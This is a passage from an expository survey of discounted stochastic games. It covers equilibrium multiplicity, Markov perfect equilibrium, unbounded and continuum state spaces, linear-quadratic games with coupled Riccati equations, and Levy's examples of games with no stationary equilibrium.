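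The map is no longer a contraction when the strategies are also unknowns. If q rises from just below 1/3 to just above it, the best reply jumps from B to A, so two almost identical profiles have images as far apart as possible. As with the two firms, the three fixed points also rule out a contraction under any distance between pairs (v, x).

Repeating the map is therefore not a reliable way to find a solution. Suppose player 1 starts with A and player 2 with B. Each player's only best reply is to switch, which gives B and A, and then each switches back. Under Fink's map they never choose the same action, and β(x) alternates between 2 and 4 for each player, although both earn nothing under these profiles. Takahashi's map also cycles, and its values settle into alternating between 8/3 and 10/3. If both players start by choosing A with probability 0.4, the first step takes them to A and they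 stay there. The process reaches the mixed solution only if it starts there.

### How many solutions to expect

The coordination game has several solutions because its reward table has several equilibria. The game between the two advertising firms has several because the firms' expectations about future values can lead to the behaviour that justifies them. In the solution where only firm 1 advertises, firm 1's value is about 2.76 higher in high demand than in low demand, so it gains from advertising whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2's value is only about 2.07 higher in high demand, below the 20/9 that would make advertising worth its cost, so it prefers not to advertise whatever firm 1 does. The one-stage game at these values therefore has a single equilibrium.

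Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, give another example, in which two firms share a market that can support only one. Using figures chosen here for simplicity, suppose a firm earns nothing per period while both are present, 1 per period once it is alone, and a single payment of 5 if it leaves, with δ = 0.9. In one solution, firm 1 leaves at once and collects 5, and firm 2's expected discounted payoff is 9. In another, the firms swap roles. In the third, each firm leaves with probability 1/9 per period, and each has an expected discounted payoff of 5.

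Some games have infinitely many solutions. If every reward is zero, for instance, every stationary profile is an equilibrium. Haller and Lagunoff proved in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games* that the number of stationary equilibria is finite for almost all rewards, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a finite number with probability 1. Herings and Peeters (2004) showed in *Stationary equilibria in stochastic games* that the number is also odd for almost all rewards.

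Doraszelski and Escobar's proof of finiteness shows why the exceptions are rare. They substitute γ(x) for the values to write the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations in the strategies alone. For almost all rewards, the matrix of derivatives of this system has full rank at every equilibrium, so each equilibrium is isolated. The set of equilibria is also compact, and a compact set of isolated points must be finite.

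Full rank also means that a small change in the game moves the equilibrium only slightly. In the exit example, raising the payment for leaving from 5 to 5.1 raises the mixed solution's probability of leaving from 0.111 to about 0.116. However, applied models often have ties or symmetries built into their rewards, and a result about almost all games may not hold for them, so Doraszelski and Escobar check their examples one at a time.

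The number of equilibria can be finite but very large. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, cite work by Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning in which models of price competition have hundreds of millions of equilibria. Blevins and Jeong study games in which each firm can act only at random moments, so two firms never act at once. This removes one source of multiplicity, the simultaneous choice in games like the coordination game. Some of their games still have several equilibria because the feedback through the values remains.

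Blevins and Jeong also find conditions that restore the contraction. Whenever a firm can act, it privately observes a random addition to the payoff from each option. Its rivals know only the probability that it will act, which changes smoothly with the continuation values instead of jumping from 0 to 1. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, the joint map on all the firms' values is a contraction and the equilibrium is unique. A weaker condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for two identical firms that may enter or leave a market and whose entry cost equals the scrap value they recover on leaving. If their private payoffs follow the standard logit distribution, a rival's presence need only change a firm's profit rate by less than 3.68 times the rate at which each firm gets to act, however patient the firms are.

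These conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium, but many games that fail them also have only one. Blevins and Jeong searched over 100 million parameter combinations for the two-firm model and found that most had only one equilibrium. Multiple equilibria were most common in the cases economists would care about, reaching 16% when the market could not profitably support both firms, the discount rate was standard and the firms could act reasonably often. These cases typically had two asymmetric equilibria that mirrored each other and one symmetric equilibrium, as with the advertising firms. The symmetric one was unstable.

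Multiple equilibria complicate fitting such a model to data. In Blevins and Jeong's simulations, an estimation method that assumed a unique equilibrium could converge to the unstable one even when the firms generating the data had played a stable one. Predicting the effects of a new policy is also difficult because the firms might play any of the equilibria after the change. When Blevins and Jeong simulated an entry subsidy, the choice of equilibrium greatly affected which firm was predicted to be in the market.

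### Equilibria that use history

The solutions of the joint system include every stationary equilibrium, but a game can also have equilibria that are not stationary. One example is the prisoners' dilemma as Doraszelski and Escobar present it. Two players each cooperate or defect, and both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, suppose the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. The players repeat this game forever with δ = 1/2.

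With one state, the continuation value is again the same whatever the players do, so each does better by defecting. The joint system has one solution, in which both always defect and the value is 0. But suppose each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both follow this *trigger strategy*, each gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. A player who deviates by defecting gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so neither gains by deviating, and both earn more than in the stationary equilibrium.

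Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, proved a *folk theorem* for stochastic games. If all players can see the state and a sufficiently informative public signal of their actions, then players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than the others could force on them, so the theory predicts very little about which payoffs they will get.

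Economists who wanted to make predictions considered only strategies that ignore irrelevant history. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, did so for two firms that take turns to set a price or quantity, each holding its choice for two periods. A firm's strategy depends only on its rival's latest choice, since nothing earlier affects profits from then on. Maskin and Tirole named an equilibrium in such strategies a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the firms' value functions and reaction functions solve another joint system of equations. They also showed that if a firm's rival ignores irrelevant history, the firm can do equally well by ignoring it too.

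In the older theory of repeated games, a firm that responds to a price cut is carrying out a threat. Maskin and Tirole wanted to model a firm that cuts its own price simply to win back its customers. In their first application, fixed costs are so high that only one firm can make a profit. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, only one firm is active. Unless the firms are very impatient, it produces more than a monopolist would in order to keep the other out. As the firms become more patient, its output approaches the level at which profit is zero.

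In many games it is less obvious which parts of the past are irrelevant. Doraszelski and Escobar add a state to the prisoners' dilemma that is "on" until someone defects and "off" from then on. This state does not affect the rewards, but including it makes the trigger strategy stationary. Whether an equilibrium counts as stationary therefore depends on what the modeller puts into the state.

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, proposed deriving the state from the payoffs. Their method groups two histories together if every player ranks the available future plans the same way after both, given that the other players also treat the two histories alike. The coarsest grouping that meets this condition defines the states. The labels "on" and "off" then merge into one, and only permanent defection remains.

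Maskin and Tirole study these equilibria partly for practical reasons. There are usually fewer of them, the strategies have fewer parameters to estimate from data, and a computer can simulate them. They also argue that these strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, that players should treat strategically identical situations identically, and that events with a minor effect on payoffs should have a minor effect on behaviour.

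Ariel Rubinstein objected to the claim of simplicity. If a bargainer's strategy is always to ask for half, the opponent must expect a demand for half in the next round even after the bargainer has asked for 60% in 17 straight rounds. Maskin and Tirole reply that the players in this story are unsure of each other's preferences, and that a model of it should let them learn from what they see.

Maskin and Tirole themselves also raise a technical objection. If a past defection changed later rewards by a billionth of a unit, "on" and "off" would become relevant to payoffs, and the trigger strategy would be Markov. They respond by keeping only the equilibria of the altered game that lie close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original, and they prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games.

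Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris later gave an argument for Markov equilibria that does not appeal to simplicity. In their games, players move one at a time, remember only a limited stretch of the past, and receive small random payoffs that only the player concerned observes. When the last player to remember some irrelevant event moves, no later player can react to that event, so it cannot affect this player's prospects. The random payoffs almost always leave a single best action, which is therefore the same whether or not the event occurred. This player acts as if the event had been forgotten, so the same reasoning applies to the player before, and repeating it leaves only Markov equilibria. The argument does not apply to the trigger strategy, because its players move simultaneously and never forget a defection. Doraszelski and Escobar show that the trigger strategy survives small private payoffs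 once the state records "on" or "off".

None of these arguments selects one Markov perfect equilibrium when there are several. All three solutions of the coordination game are Markov perfect equilibria, including the one in which the players mostly fail to coordinate or settle for B.

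## From 1965: infinite state sets, and why the value function must be bounded

The results so far assume finitely many states. In many models, the state has no natural limit, as when it is the length of a queue or a firm's cash reserves. Fink ended the 1964 paper with a remark about countably many states, which can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof still works if no cost exceeds some fixed M in absolute value and the search for values considers only bounded sequences, whose absolute values stay below one finite limit across all states.

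With infinitely many states, a strategy is an infinite list of mixed actions, so the proof needs the Fan–Glicksberg extension of Kakutani's theorem, which Takahashi used. The bound on the values matters when taking limits in Fink's proof. Play reaches states far down the list with tiny probability, so if all the values stay below M/(1−δ), those states add almost nothing to anyone's expected payoff. Without such a bound, their values could be large enough to offset the tiny probabilities.

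David Blackwell treated the one-player case a year later in *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965). Blackwell's test for a contraction requires that raising the continuation values never lowers today's values, and that adding a constant c to every continuation value raises today's values by at most δc. If two value functions differ by at most D, these conditions imply that the resulting values for today differ by at most δD. The argument requires D to be finite.

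### A solution that earns nothing

Suppose a single player starts in one of the states 0, 1, 2, … and has two options in each. Stopping pays 1 and ends the game. Continuing pays nothing and moves the player up one state. The discount factor is 1/2, so the value function must satisfy

v(n) = max(1, v(n+1)/2).

One solution is v(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ with the strategy "always continue". Continuing from state n is worth half of 2ⁿ⁺², which is 2ⁿ⁺¹. This is at least 2, so it beats stopping, and condition (A) holds. It also equals v(n), so condition (B) holds. But a player who always continues receives nothing, while stopping at once pays 1.

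The player never receives the supposed value of 2 in state 0 as a reward. After T moves, the player has collected nothing and is in state T, where the value is 2ᵀ⁺¹. This value is still 2 when discounted back to the start, because the doubling at each step exactly cancels the discounting.

The equation has infinitely many solutions like this one. If v(n) is above 1 in some state n, v(n+1) must be twice as large, and the doubling continues in every later state. The only bounded solution is therefore v = 1 in every state, with the strategy "stop", and it is the correct one.

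### Why a bounded solution is an equilibrium

Suppose that v and x satisfy (A) and (B) in every state, that no reward exceeds M in absolute value, and that v is bounded. Then x is a stationary equilibrium and v gives its payoffs, however many states there are.

The value function v obeys the same bound as any discounted total of rewards. Let K be the smallest number that no value exceeds in absolute value. By (B), every value is an expected reward plus δ times an expected continuation value, so it is at most M + δK in absolute value. Hence K ≤ M + δK. Subtracting δK from both sides gives K ≤ M/(1−δ), but this step is valid only if K is finite.

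Suppose the game stops after T stages and each player i then receives v_i of the state reached. At stage T the continuation values are v, so x is an equilibrium of the one-stage game by (A), and its payoffs are again v by (B). Stage T−1 therefore has the same continuation values, and the argument repeats at every earlier stage. By this backward recursion, if the other players follow x, player i gets exactly v_i(s) from state s by following x and at most v_i(s) from any other strategy, even one that uses the whole history.

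The original game differs from this one only after stage T, where the players collect further rewards instead of the final payment. Neither the payment nor the value of those rewards exceeds M/(1−δ), and both are discounted by δᵀ. Cutting the game off therefore changes the payoff of any strategy by at most 2δᵀM/(1−δ), and a deviation from x can gain at most twice that amount in the original game. With δ = 0.9 and M = 3, this bound is about 0.003 for T = 100 and less than a millionth for T = 200. The gain doesn't depend on T, and the bound goes to zero as T grows, so the gain cannot be positive.

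*Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* gives this proof with a belief about private information as the state, but the argument does not depend on that interpretation.

The converse also holds when rewards are bounded, because the payoffs of a stationary equilibrium cannot exceed M/(1−δ) and therefore form a bounded solution. The guarantee does not establish that a bounded solution exists. One does exist for countably many states and finitely many actions, by Fink's remark, but with a continuum of states there may be none, and strategies must also be measurable.

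The proof needs v to be bounded only so that the final payment becomes negligible. It still works for an unbounded v if, for every player i, δᵀ times the expected absolute value of v_i at the cut-off tends to 0 as T grows, both when everyone follows x and when only i deviates from it. If rewards are unbounded, the discounted rewards after the cut-off must also become negligible. The stopping example violates the condition on v under "always continue", where the discounted final payment is 2 for every T.

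### Rewards without an upper limit

The cost of keeping customers waiting grows with the length of the queue, so no single M bounds the rewards in every state of a queueing game. In the 1970s Jaap Wessels handled this for a single decision-maker by measuring values relative to a *weight* w(s), a function that is at least 1 in every state and may grow without limit. No reward in state s may exceed w(s) in absolute value, and the expected weight of the next state must be at most g·w(s) whatever the players do, where g is a fixed growth factor with δg < 1.

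The distance between two value functions v and v′ is now the supremum over states s of |v(s) − v′(s)|/w(s). If this distance is at most D, the payoffs in their one-stage games at s differ by at most δD times the expected weight of the next state. That expected weight is at most g·w(s), so the payoffs differ by at most δgD·w(s). The proofs that relied on a contraction with factor δ can therefore use one with factor δg. The bound on the values becomes w(s)/(1−δg). The weaker condition also holds, because the expected weight after T stages is at most gᵀ times its starting level, and (δg)ᵀ tends to 0.

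In the stopping example, a weight that grew as fast as v(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ would have to double at every step. Then g would be 2 and δg would be 1, which just fails the requirement.

A suitable weight can be hard to find. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, give an example in which one player moves up through the states 1, 2, 3, …, at a cost of at most 1 per step. Stopping in state n leads to a final cost of up to n+1. A weight equal to 1 while the player continues and to the size of the final cost afterwards fails, because stopping in state n can raise it from 1 to n+1, and no fixed g covers every n. Using n as the weight of state n gives a growth factor of 2, because the weight doubles between the first two states, and this rules out discount factors of 1/2 or more. Adding a constant d to the weights lowers the factor to 1 + 1/(1+d). For δ = 0.9, d = 9 gives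 g = 1.1 and δg = 0.99, just below the limit of 1.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prefer a condition that requires no growth factor. The expected discounted weight after date k must tend to 0 as k grows, at the same rate for all strategies, and very large weights must contribute little to the expected weight at each date. The obvious weight in their example satisfies this condition for every discount factor below 1, because the bill grows by at most 1 per step while discounting shrinks it geometrically.

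Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use this condition to prove that stationary equilibria exist in games with countably many states where each player minimises one cost and must keep other costs below set limits. For example, a network user may want to lose as little data as possible without exceeding a maximum delay. The proof assumes that, whatever stationary strategies the others choose, each player has a strategy that keeps the limited costs strictly below their limits. The limits apply to a player's discounted total, so the player cannot check them one state at a time as in condition (A), and the proof uses the discounted frequency of each combination of state and action.

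### A discount factor that depends on the state

If a firm's cost of borrowing depends on its cash reserves, so does the rate at which it should discount future profits. Feng and Guo use this example to motivate their paper on zero-sum games, which replaces the constant discount factor δ with a function α(s) of the state. A reward's total discount is the product of the factors of the states that play has passed through. The players influence which states those are, so they also influence how heavily they discount the future.

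Feng and Guo replace the single discount factor δ with factors α(s) that depend on the state. They require that the least upper bound ᾱ of these factors be below 1, and that ᾱg be below 1, where g is the growth factor of the weight. The total discount after T stages is then at most ᾱᵀ. Their value operator is a contraction with factor ᾱg, and they show that its fixed point is the value of the game by cutting the game off at stage T and letting T go to infinity.

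It would not be enough for each α(s) to be below 1. Suppose the discount factor in state n of the stopping example is 1 − 1/(n+2)², which approaches 1 as n grows. The product of these factors from state 0 onwards is 1/2, so discounting never reduces an amount by more than half. The function v(n) = 4(n+1)/(n+2) solves the equation with "always continue" and is bounded, rising from 2 towards 4, but "always continue" earns nothing. Boundedness rules out false solutions only if discounting eventually shrinks any fixed amount towards zero.

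Accuracy in a weighted norm also depends on the state. When the operator is applied repeatedly, Feng and Guo's bound on the error is proportional to the state's weight, so no fixed number of steps guarantees the same accuracy in every state. They obtain a uniform bound for games where the two players' payoffs for stopping differ in only finitely many states.

### Linear-quadratic games

In a *linear-quadratic game*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. Engineers use these games to model several controllers acting on one system. The state and the actions can be any real numbers, so the costs have no upper limit. Researchers usually look for solutions with quadratic value functions and linear strategies, which reduces the joint system to equations in a few coefficients.

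In a two-player example, the state is a single number s. The next state is 2s + u₁ + u₂, where u_i is player i's action, so s doubles at every stage if both actions are zero. Player i's cost per stage is s² + u_i², and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. Suppose both players have the value function ps², which is a cost they minimise, and use the rule u = ks.

If the other player uses ks, a player chooses u to minimise s² + u² + 0.9p((2+k)s + u)². Setting the derivative to zero and then u = ks gives condition (A):

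k = −1.8p/(1 + 1.8p).

The next state is then 2s/(1 + 1.8p). Condition (B) is p = 1 + k² + 0.9p(2+2k)², and substituting for k simplifies it to

p = 2 − 1/(1 + 1.8p)².

This is a cubic equation in p, with three real roots:

| p | Each player's action | Next state | Actual discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | −0.78s | 0.44s | 1.95s² |
| −0.18 | 0.48s | 2.95s | infinite |
| −0.88 | −2.70s | −3.40s | infinite |

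All three satisfy both conditions, and in each the action minimises the one-stage cost. But a negative p would mean a negative total cost, which is impossible when every stage has a positive cost. In both negative solutions the state grows without bound. This does not show in the value function, because it counts ever larger gains that never arrive, as in the stopping example.

The solution with p = 1.95 is an equilibrium even though its value function is unbounded. If both players follow it, the state shrinks by more than half at each stage, so the discounted final payment tends to 0. A player may deviate to any strategy, including one that is non-linear or uses the whole history. If the player's total cost is then infinite, the deviation is no improvement. If it is finite, the discounted values of s² add up to a finite number, so they tend to 0, and so does the discounted final payment.

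Both players would do better if they cooperated. To minimise their combined cost, each would choose −0.87s, and each player's total cost would be 1.87s². In equilibrium each chooses an action closer to zero, because part of the benefit goes to the other player.

When the state is a vector, each player's p becomes a matrix, and the joint system becomes one matrix equation per player. These are called *coupled Riccati equations* because each one contains the other players' strategies.

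### How many solutions the Riccati equations have

Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, study discounted games with a one-dimensional state and N players who use linear rules. If all players put the same weight on the state, there is exactly one equilibrium in which they use the same rule and the state converges to zero. They find it by solving a cubic with three real roots, only one of which keeps the state stable.

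Players may also use different rules in a solution. Suppose the state in the example triples instead of doubling when nobody acts. In the symmetric solution, each player chooses −1.28s and has a cost of 3.20s². In another solution, one player chooses −2.17s and has a cost of 6.51s², while the other chooses −0.46s and has a cost of 1.38s². The third solution swaps the players. Like the firm that does all the advertising, the player who does more cannot gain by doing less, since the other player's rule leaves most of the growth in place.

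For two players, these extra solutions appear when the state's own growth factor exceeds 1 + √(1 + 1/δ), which is about 2.45 for δ = 0.9, so the example with a factor of 2 has only one equilibrium. For N players, the number of equilibria can reach 2ᴺ − 1. Cavalagli and colleagues derive the general count from an assumption about the roots of an equation that they checked numerically but did not prove. In their experiments with seven players, the number of equilibria ranged from 1 to 127 and was largest when the players' weights on the state were similar.

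In a discounted game, unlike an undiscounted one, the state can grow forever in equilibrium. The total cost stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor below 1/√δ per stage (1.41 for δ = 0.5), and impatient players may not find it worth the effort to stop the growth. This happened in one of Cavalagli and colleagues' seven-player games when the discount factor was low. It cannot happen if at least one player's weight on the state exceeds (1−δ)²/(4δ²), which is 0.25 for δ = 0.5 and about 0.003 for δ = 0.9.

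Much less is known when the state is a vector. No solution exists if a part of the state that enters every player's cost grows too fast and no player can influence it, because every strategy then has infinite cost. Beyond such cases, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, which studies average rather than discounted costs, notes that the known existence conditions for one dimension have not been extended to several dimensions.

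The same paper shows that every positive definite solution of its undiscounted Riccati equations is an equilibrium if every direction of the state adds to every player's cost. If some direction adds nothing to a player's cost, that player's equation may have several solutions, and the one with the lowest cost may let the state grow in that direction. One remedy is to add a small cost in every direction, although this changes the game slightly.

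For discounted games with vector states, *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit conditions under which a solution exists and backward recursion from zero terminal costs converges to it. Roughly, the conditions require that the state decay to zero when nobody acts and that the players' actions have little effect on it. In one range of parameters that meets them, the state shrinks by at least 40% per stage when nobody acts, and the players' combined effect on it is at most 0.06 per unit of action. The error in the cost matrices after k steps is then at most 0.8 × 0.64ᵏ. The proof relies on the recursion being a contraction on a region of small cost matrices, which therefore contains exactly one solution.

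There can be other solutions outside the region. Huang and colleagues construct a game with four players, three state variables and δ = 0.99 that meets their conditions and has infinitely many equilibria if players can deviate only to strategies that keep the state stable. They start from a two-player game with a one-dimensional state z, in which the other player's action adds five times as much to a player's cost as an equal action of their own. This game has two symmetric solutions. In one, the players hardly act, and the coefficient p of the value function pz²/2 is below 0.004. In the other, each player chooses about −14z and p is about 220. The players choose such large actions because they expect high costs in the next period, when both will respond just as strongly to the state and each player's action will raise the other's cost.

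In a plane, the players can follow the lower-cost solution along one direction and the higher-cost solution along the perpendicular direction. The game is the same in every direction, so rotating this pair of directions by any angle gives a different equilibrium. Adding the third state variable and fixed targets for the players to track preserves all these equilibria. Their cost matrices all have norms above 219, whereas the recursion is a contraction only in a region where the norm is at most 0.009.

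## 1976 to 2017: a continuum of states, and games with no stationary solution

When the state is a price or a stock of capital, it can take any value in an interval, so there are uncountably many states. A bounded solution of the joint system is still an equilibrium, but bounded rewards and discounting no longer guarantee that such a solution exists. According to Page (2016), in *Stationary Markov Equilibria for Approximable Discounted Stochastic Games*, whether they guarantee one was an open question from 1976 until 2013, when it was shown that they do not.

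### What goes wrong on an interval

A stationary strategy now assigns a mixed action to every point of an interval, and it must be a *measurable* function. The set of states where a player chooses A, for example, must have a well-defined probability, or the expected payoffs are undefined.

Sums over next states also become integrals. Page (2016), in *On K-Class Discounted Stochastic Games*, writes out the joint system for this case. Apart from a rescaling of rewards, condition (B) is

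v_i(s) = r_i(s,x(s)) + δ_i ∫ v_i(s') q(s'|s,x(s)) dλ(s').

Here λ is one fixed probability distribution over the states, and q is now a density relative to λ. Every transition must have such a density, a condition called *absolute continuity*. This excludes, for example, a game whose state always moves from s to exactly s/2 when λ is uniform, because a single point has probability zero under λ. The results below assume absolute continuity unless stated otherwise. They also assume that rewards and densities vary continuously with the actions.

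Kakutani's argument requires the set of bounded functions to be compact, which it is under *weak convergence*. Functions fₙ converge weakly to f if their average over every set of positive probability converges to the average of f over that set. Continuation values enter players' payoffs only as averages, so if vₙ converges weakly to v, the payoffs of every one-stage game converge too.

The difficulty comes from the equilibria of those games, because a weak limit of equilibrium reward functions need not be an equilibrium reward function. In the coordination game of the 1964 section, both players receive 2 if they choose A, 1 if they choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Suppose the state is a number drawn afresh from [0,1] at each stage, whatever the players do. For every n, there is an equilibrium in which the interval is divided into 2ⁿ equal slices and both players choose A on the first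 slice, B on the second, and so on in alternation. As the slices get thinner, the average reward over any fixed interval approaches 1.5, so the reward functions converge weakly to 1.5 everywhere. But the coordination game's equilibria give each player only 2, 1 or 2/3.

Each player's strategy converges weakly to "choose A with probability one half" in every state. This limit is not an equilibrium, because the only best reply to it is A. The limit preserves how often each player chooses A, but not the fact that they choose it in the same states. If the players tossed independent coins, they would earn 0.75 on average, not 1.5.

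Fink's proof therefore fails at its last step, because the graph of best replies is no longer closed. A map on value functions alone also fails, because the set {2, 1, 2/3} is not convex. With countably many states, weak convergence implies convergence in every state that has positive probability, so this kind of alternation cannot average out in the limit.

### Additive games

In 1976, Himmelberg, Parthasarathy, Raghavan and Van Vleck solved the problem for two players with *separable* rewards and transitions. Each player's reward is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the state and the first player's action, and one that depends only on the state and the second player's action. The transition density has the same form.

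Given the continuation values, the rival's action then adds a constant to a player's payoff, so it does not affect which action is best. Each player's best mixed actions form a convex set, and any combination of the two players' best mixed actions is an equilibrium. Payoffs are sums of linear terms, so the equilibrium payoffs also form a convex set. Taking weak limits of strategies causes no problem here because payoffs do not depend on how the players coordinate their actions.

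The two advertising firms play an additive game because the effects of their advertising add up. At the values that leave both firms indifferent, their possible payoffs in low demand fill a square.

The 1976 theorem guaranteed only that no player gains by deviating from *almost* every starting state. Page credits Parthasarathy and Nowak with extending it to all starting states in the 1980s. Other authors kept general rewards and transitions but looked for stationary *ε-equilibria*, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Under the density condition, these exist for every ε above 0, so only exact stationary equilibria may not exist.

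### Remembering the last state

Jean-François Mertens and Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that an equilibrium exists if strategies can depend on the whole history, and Eilon Solan gave another proof in 1998 under the density condition. The coordination game suggests why it helps to let strategies depend on history.

Suppose the limiting argument requires a payoff of 1.5 in each next state. No equilibrium of the one-stage game gives that payoff, but the players in the current state care only about the expected payoff. If no next state has positive probability, the players can divide the next states into two parts, choose A in one and B in the other, and keep the expectation at 1.5. A theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that such a division exists, even for several players' payoffs at once.

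The right division depends on the density from which the new state is drawn, and so on the previous state and actions, which players must therefore remember. *Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (Fu and Page, 2022) summarises two later results that limit how much players need to remember. Barelli and Duggan (2014) proved that the previous state and actions are enough. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2016) proved that the previous state alone is enough under an extra condition on the transitions.

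### A public random signal

Players need no memory if they all see the same random signal before acting. In the coordination game they can choose A on heads and B on tails, which earns 1.5 in every state. In general, a signal lets them achieve any weighted average of the equilibrium payoffs in a state.

This replaces each set of equilibrium payoffs by its *convex hull*, the set of all such averages. In each state, a weak limit of equilibrium payoff functions lies in the hull, so the new map has convex images and a closed graph. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives a fixed point. Nowak and Raghavan used this argument in *Existence of stationary correlated equilibria with symmetric information for discounted stochastic games* (1992). With n players, a signal that selects among at most n+1 stationary profiles is enough, because any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is an average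 of at most n+1 points of the set.

The result is a stationary *correlated* equilibrium, in which actions depend on the current state and signal. This requires the players to have a signal that the rewards and transitions do not provide.

### Noise that is part of the game

Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, uses part of the state as the signal. A state has two parts, h and r. The noise r has a continuous distribution that may depend on the new h but not directly on the previous state or actions. The noise may affect rewards, as a demand shock does. A public signal is the special case in which the noise affects neither rewards nor transitions.

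*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013; final version 2017) generalises this. Its short proof shows exactly what the noise does. Suppose the density of the next state (h', r') depends on h' but not on r'.

1. Allow averages of equilibrium payoffs, as a public signal would, and find a fixed point v'.
2. For each h', assign actual equilibrium payoffs to the different values of r' so that their average over r' equals the average of v'. This is possible because r' takes a continuum of values.
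3. Call the new function v*. Players looking ahead see only the averages over r', which have not changed, so every one-stage game has the same payoffs under v* as under v'. Each value of v* is an equilibrium payoff of these games, so v* and the matching strategies solve the joint system.

He and Sun require that the transition densities never fully identify the state on any set of positive probability, a condition they call a *coarser transition kernel*. The state need not split into two parts. The density may also be a finite sum of terms, each the product of a coarse density and a fixed function of the next state. This allows the distribution of a shock to depend on discrete choices made in the previous period.

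One application extends Maskin and Tirole's price competition between two firms. Each firm picks from a finite list of prices, and the firms allowed to change their price are drawn at random each period. The distribution of demand shocks depends on the old and new prices and on which firms could change theirs. He and Sun's theorem covers this game, but Duggan's does not, because last period's prices affect the shock directly.

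He and Sun also show that their condition is tight for this method of proof. If the densities determine the state on some set of positive probability, step 2 fails for some collections of payoff sets. It can also fail if the finite sum is replaced by an infinite one. A game may violate the condition and still have a stationary equilibrium, as additive games can.

### Levy's first game: no measurable strategy

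For any discount factor, *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) constructs such a game with deterministic state transitions, so the density condition fails.

The players take turns in a fixed cycle. A state consists of the player whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of entries, each +1 or −1. The player to move chooses L or R. The game then either stops or passes to the next player, with the first entry of the sequence deleted. If that next player chooses L, the player who has just moved collects a reward worth 1 after discounting. The cycle is so long that a player's own next turn is worth almost nothing, so the mover compares only these payoffs:

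| First entry | Choosing L | Choosing R |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | play continues; worth the probability that the next player chooses L | play stops; worth 0.3 |
| −1 | play stops; worth 0.7 | play continues; worth the probability that the next player chooses L |

If the next player's choice is certain, the mover copies it when the first entry is +1 and reverses it when the first entry is −1. Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists, and let the entries of the sequence be independent fair coin tosses.

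1. Almost no state has a mixed choice. A mover mixes only if the next player chooses L with probability near 0.3 (after a +1) or near 0.7 (after a −1), so the next player must be mixing too. Each state has two predecessors, which differ only in the deleted entry, and at most one of them can be mixing. If the mixing states had probability μ, the states that follow them would have probability 2μ and would all be mixing states. Hence 2μ ≤ μ, so μ = 0.
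2. Changing a single entry of the sequence reverses the current mover's choice, because the players copy or reverse one another all the way back to the present. The mover therefore chooses L for exactly half of all sequences.
3. Swapping two entries of the sequence changes either none of them or two, so it leaves the choice as it was. A theorem of Hewitt and Savage states that a measurable set of random sequences unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1. It cannot have probability one half.

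In effect, the strategy would have to depend on whether an infinite sequence contains an even or an odd number of −1s.

An equilibrium is easy to describe if the players can remember where the game began. It prescribes L to the first player, and each later prescription copies or reverses the one before. The prescription at a state may then depend on where play started, so the strategy is not stationary.

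Levy shows that this game has no stationary ε-equilibrium when ε is small, and that neither slight changes to the rewards, transitions or discount factors nor a public signal would create one. The game also has no equilibrium that holds after every history in strategies that depend only on the state and the date. The same lack of densities arises when the state is a belief that players update by an exact formula.

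### The eight-player game

Levy's paper contained a second example, meant to show that the density condition does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium either. Andrew McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, replaced the example with a new game by Levy.

The state t is a number in [0,1]. State 1 is absorbing and has zero rewards. There are eight players, A, B, C, C′, D, D′, E and F, and all rewards are proportional to 1−t. C, C′, D and D′ each choose 0 or 1. If h of them choose 1, then with probability (1−t)h/64 the next state is uniformly distributed between t and 1, and otherwise the game moves to state 1. The state therefore never decreases, and at each stage play continues with probability at most 1/16.

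A chooses U or D and B chooses L, M or R. Both receive 1 for the four combinations in the table and 0 for the other two. Their choices also impose losses on C and D:

| A and B choose | Loss to C | Loss to D |
|---|---|---|
| U, L | −1 | 1 |
| U, M | 1 | 1 |
| D, M | 1 | −1 |
| D, R | −1 | −1 |

The equilibria between A and B are these four combinations and the mixtures of neighbouring rows. Across these equilibria, the pair of losses covers three sides of a square around (0, 0). No equilibrium gives (0, 0), although the average of the four rows is (0, 0).

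The other players link these losses to the future. C′ receives the opposite of C's reward, and the two also play a small game in which C wants their choices to differ and C′ wants them to match. Choosing 1 makes play more likely to continue, so C chooses 1 slightly more than half the time if C expects gains from later states, and slightly less if C expects losses. D and D′ do the same. E and F earn rewards for guessing which choices C and D favor. Their guesses change the payoffs of A and B slightly, leaving as the only equilibrium the row of the table that imposes a loss on a player who expects gains and a gain on a player who expects losses.

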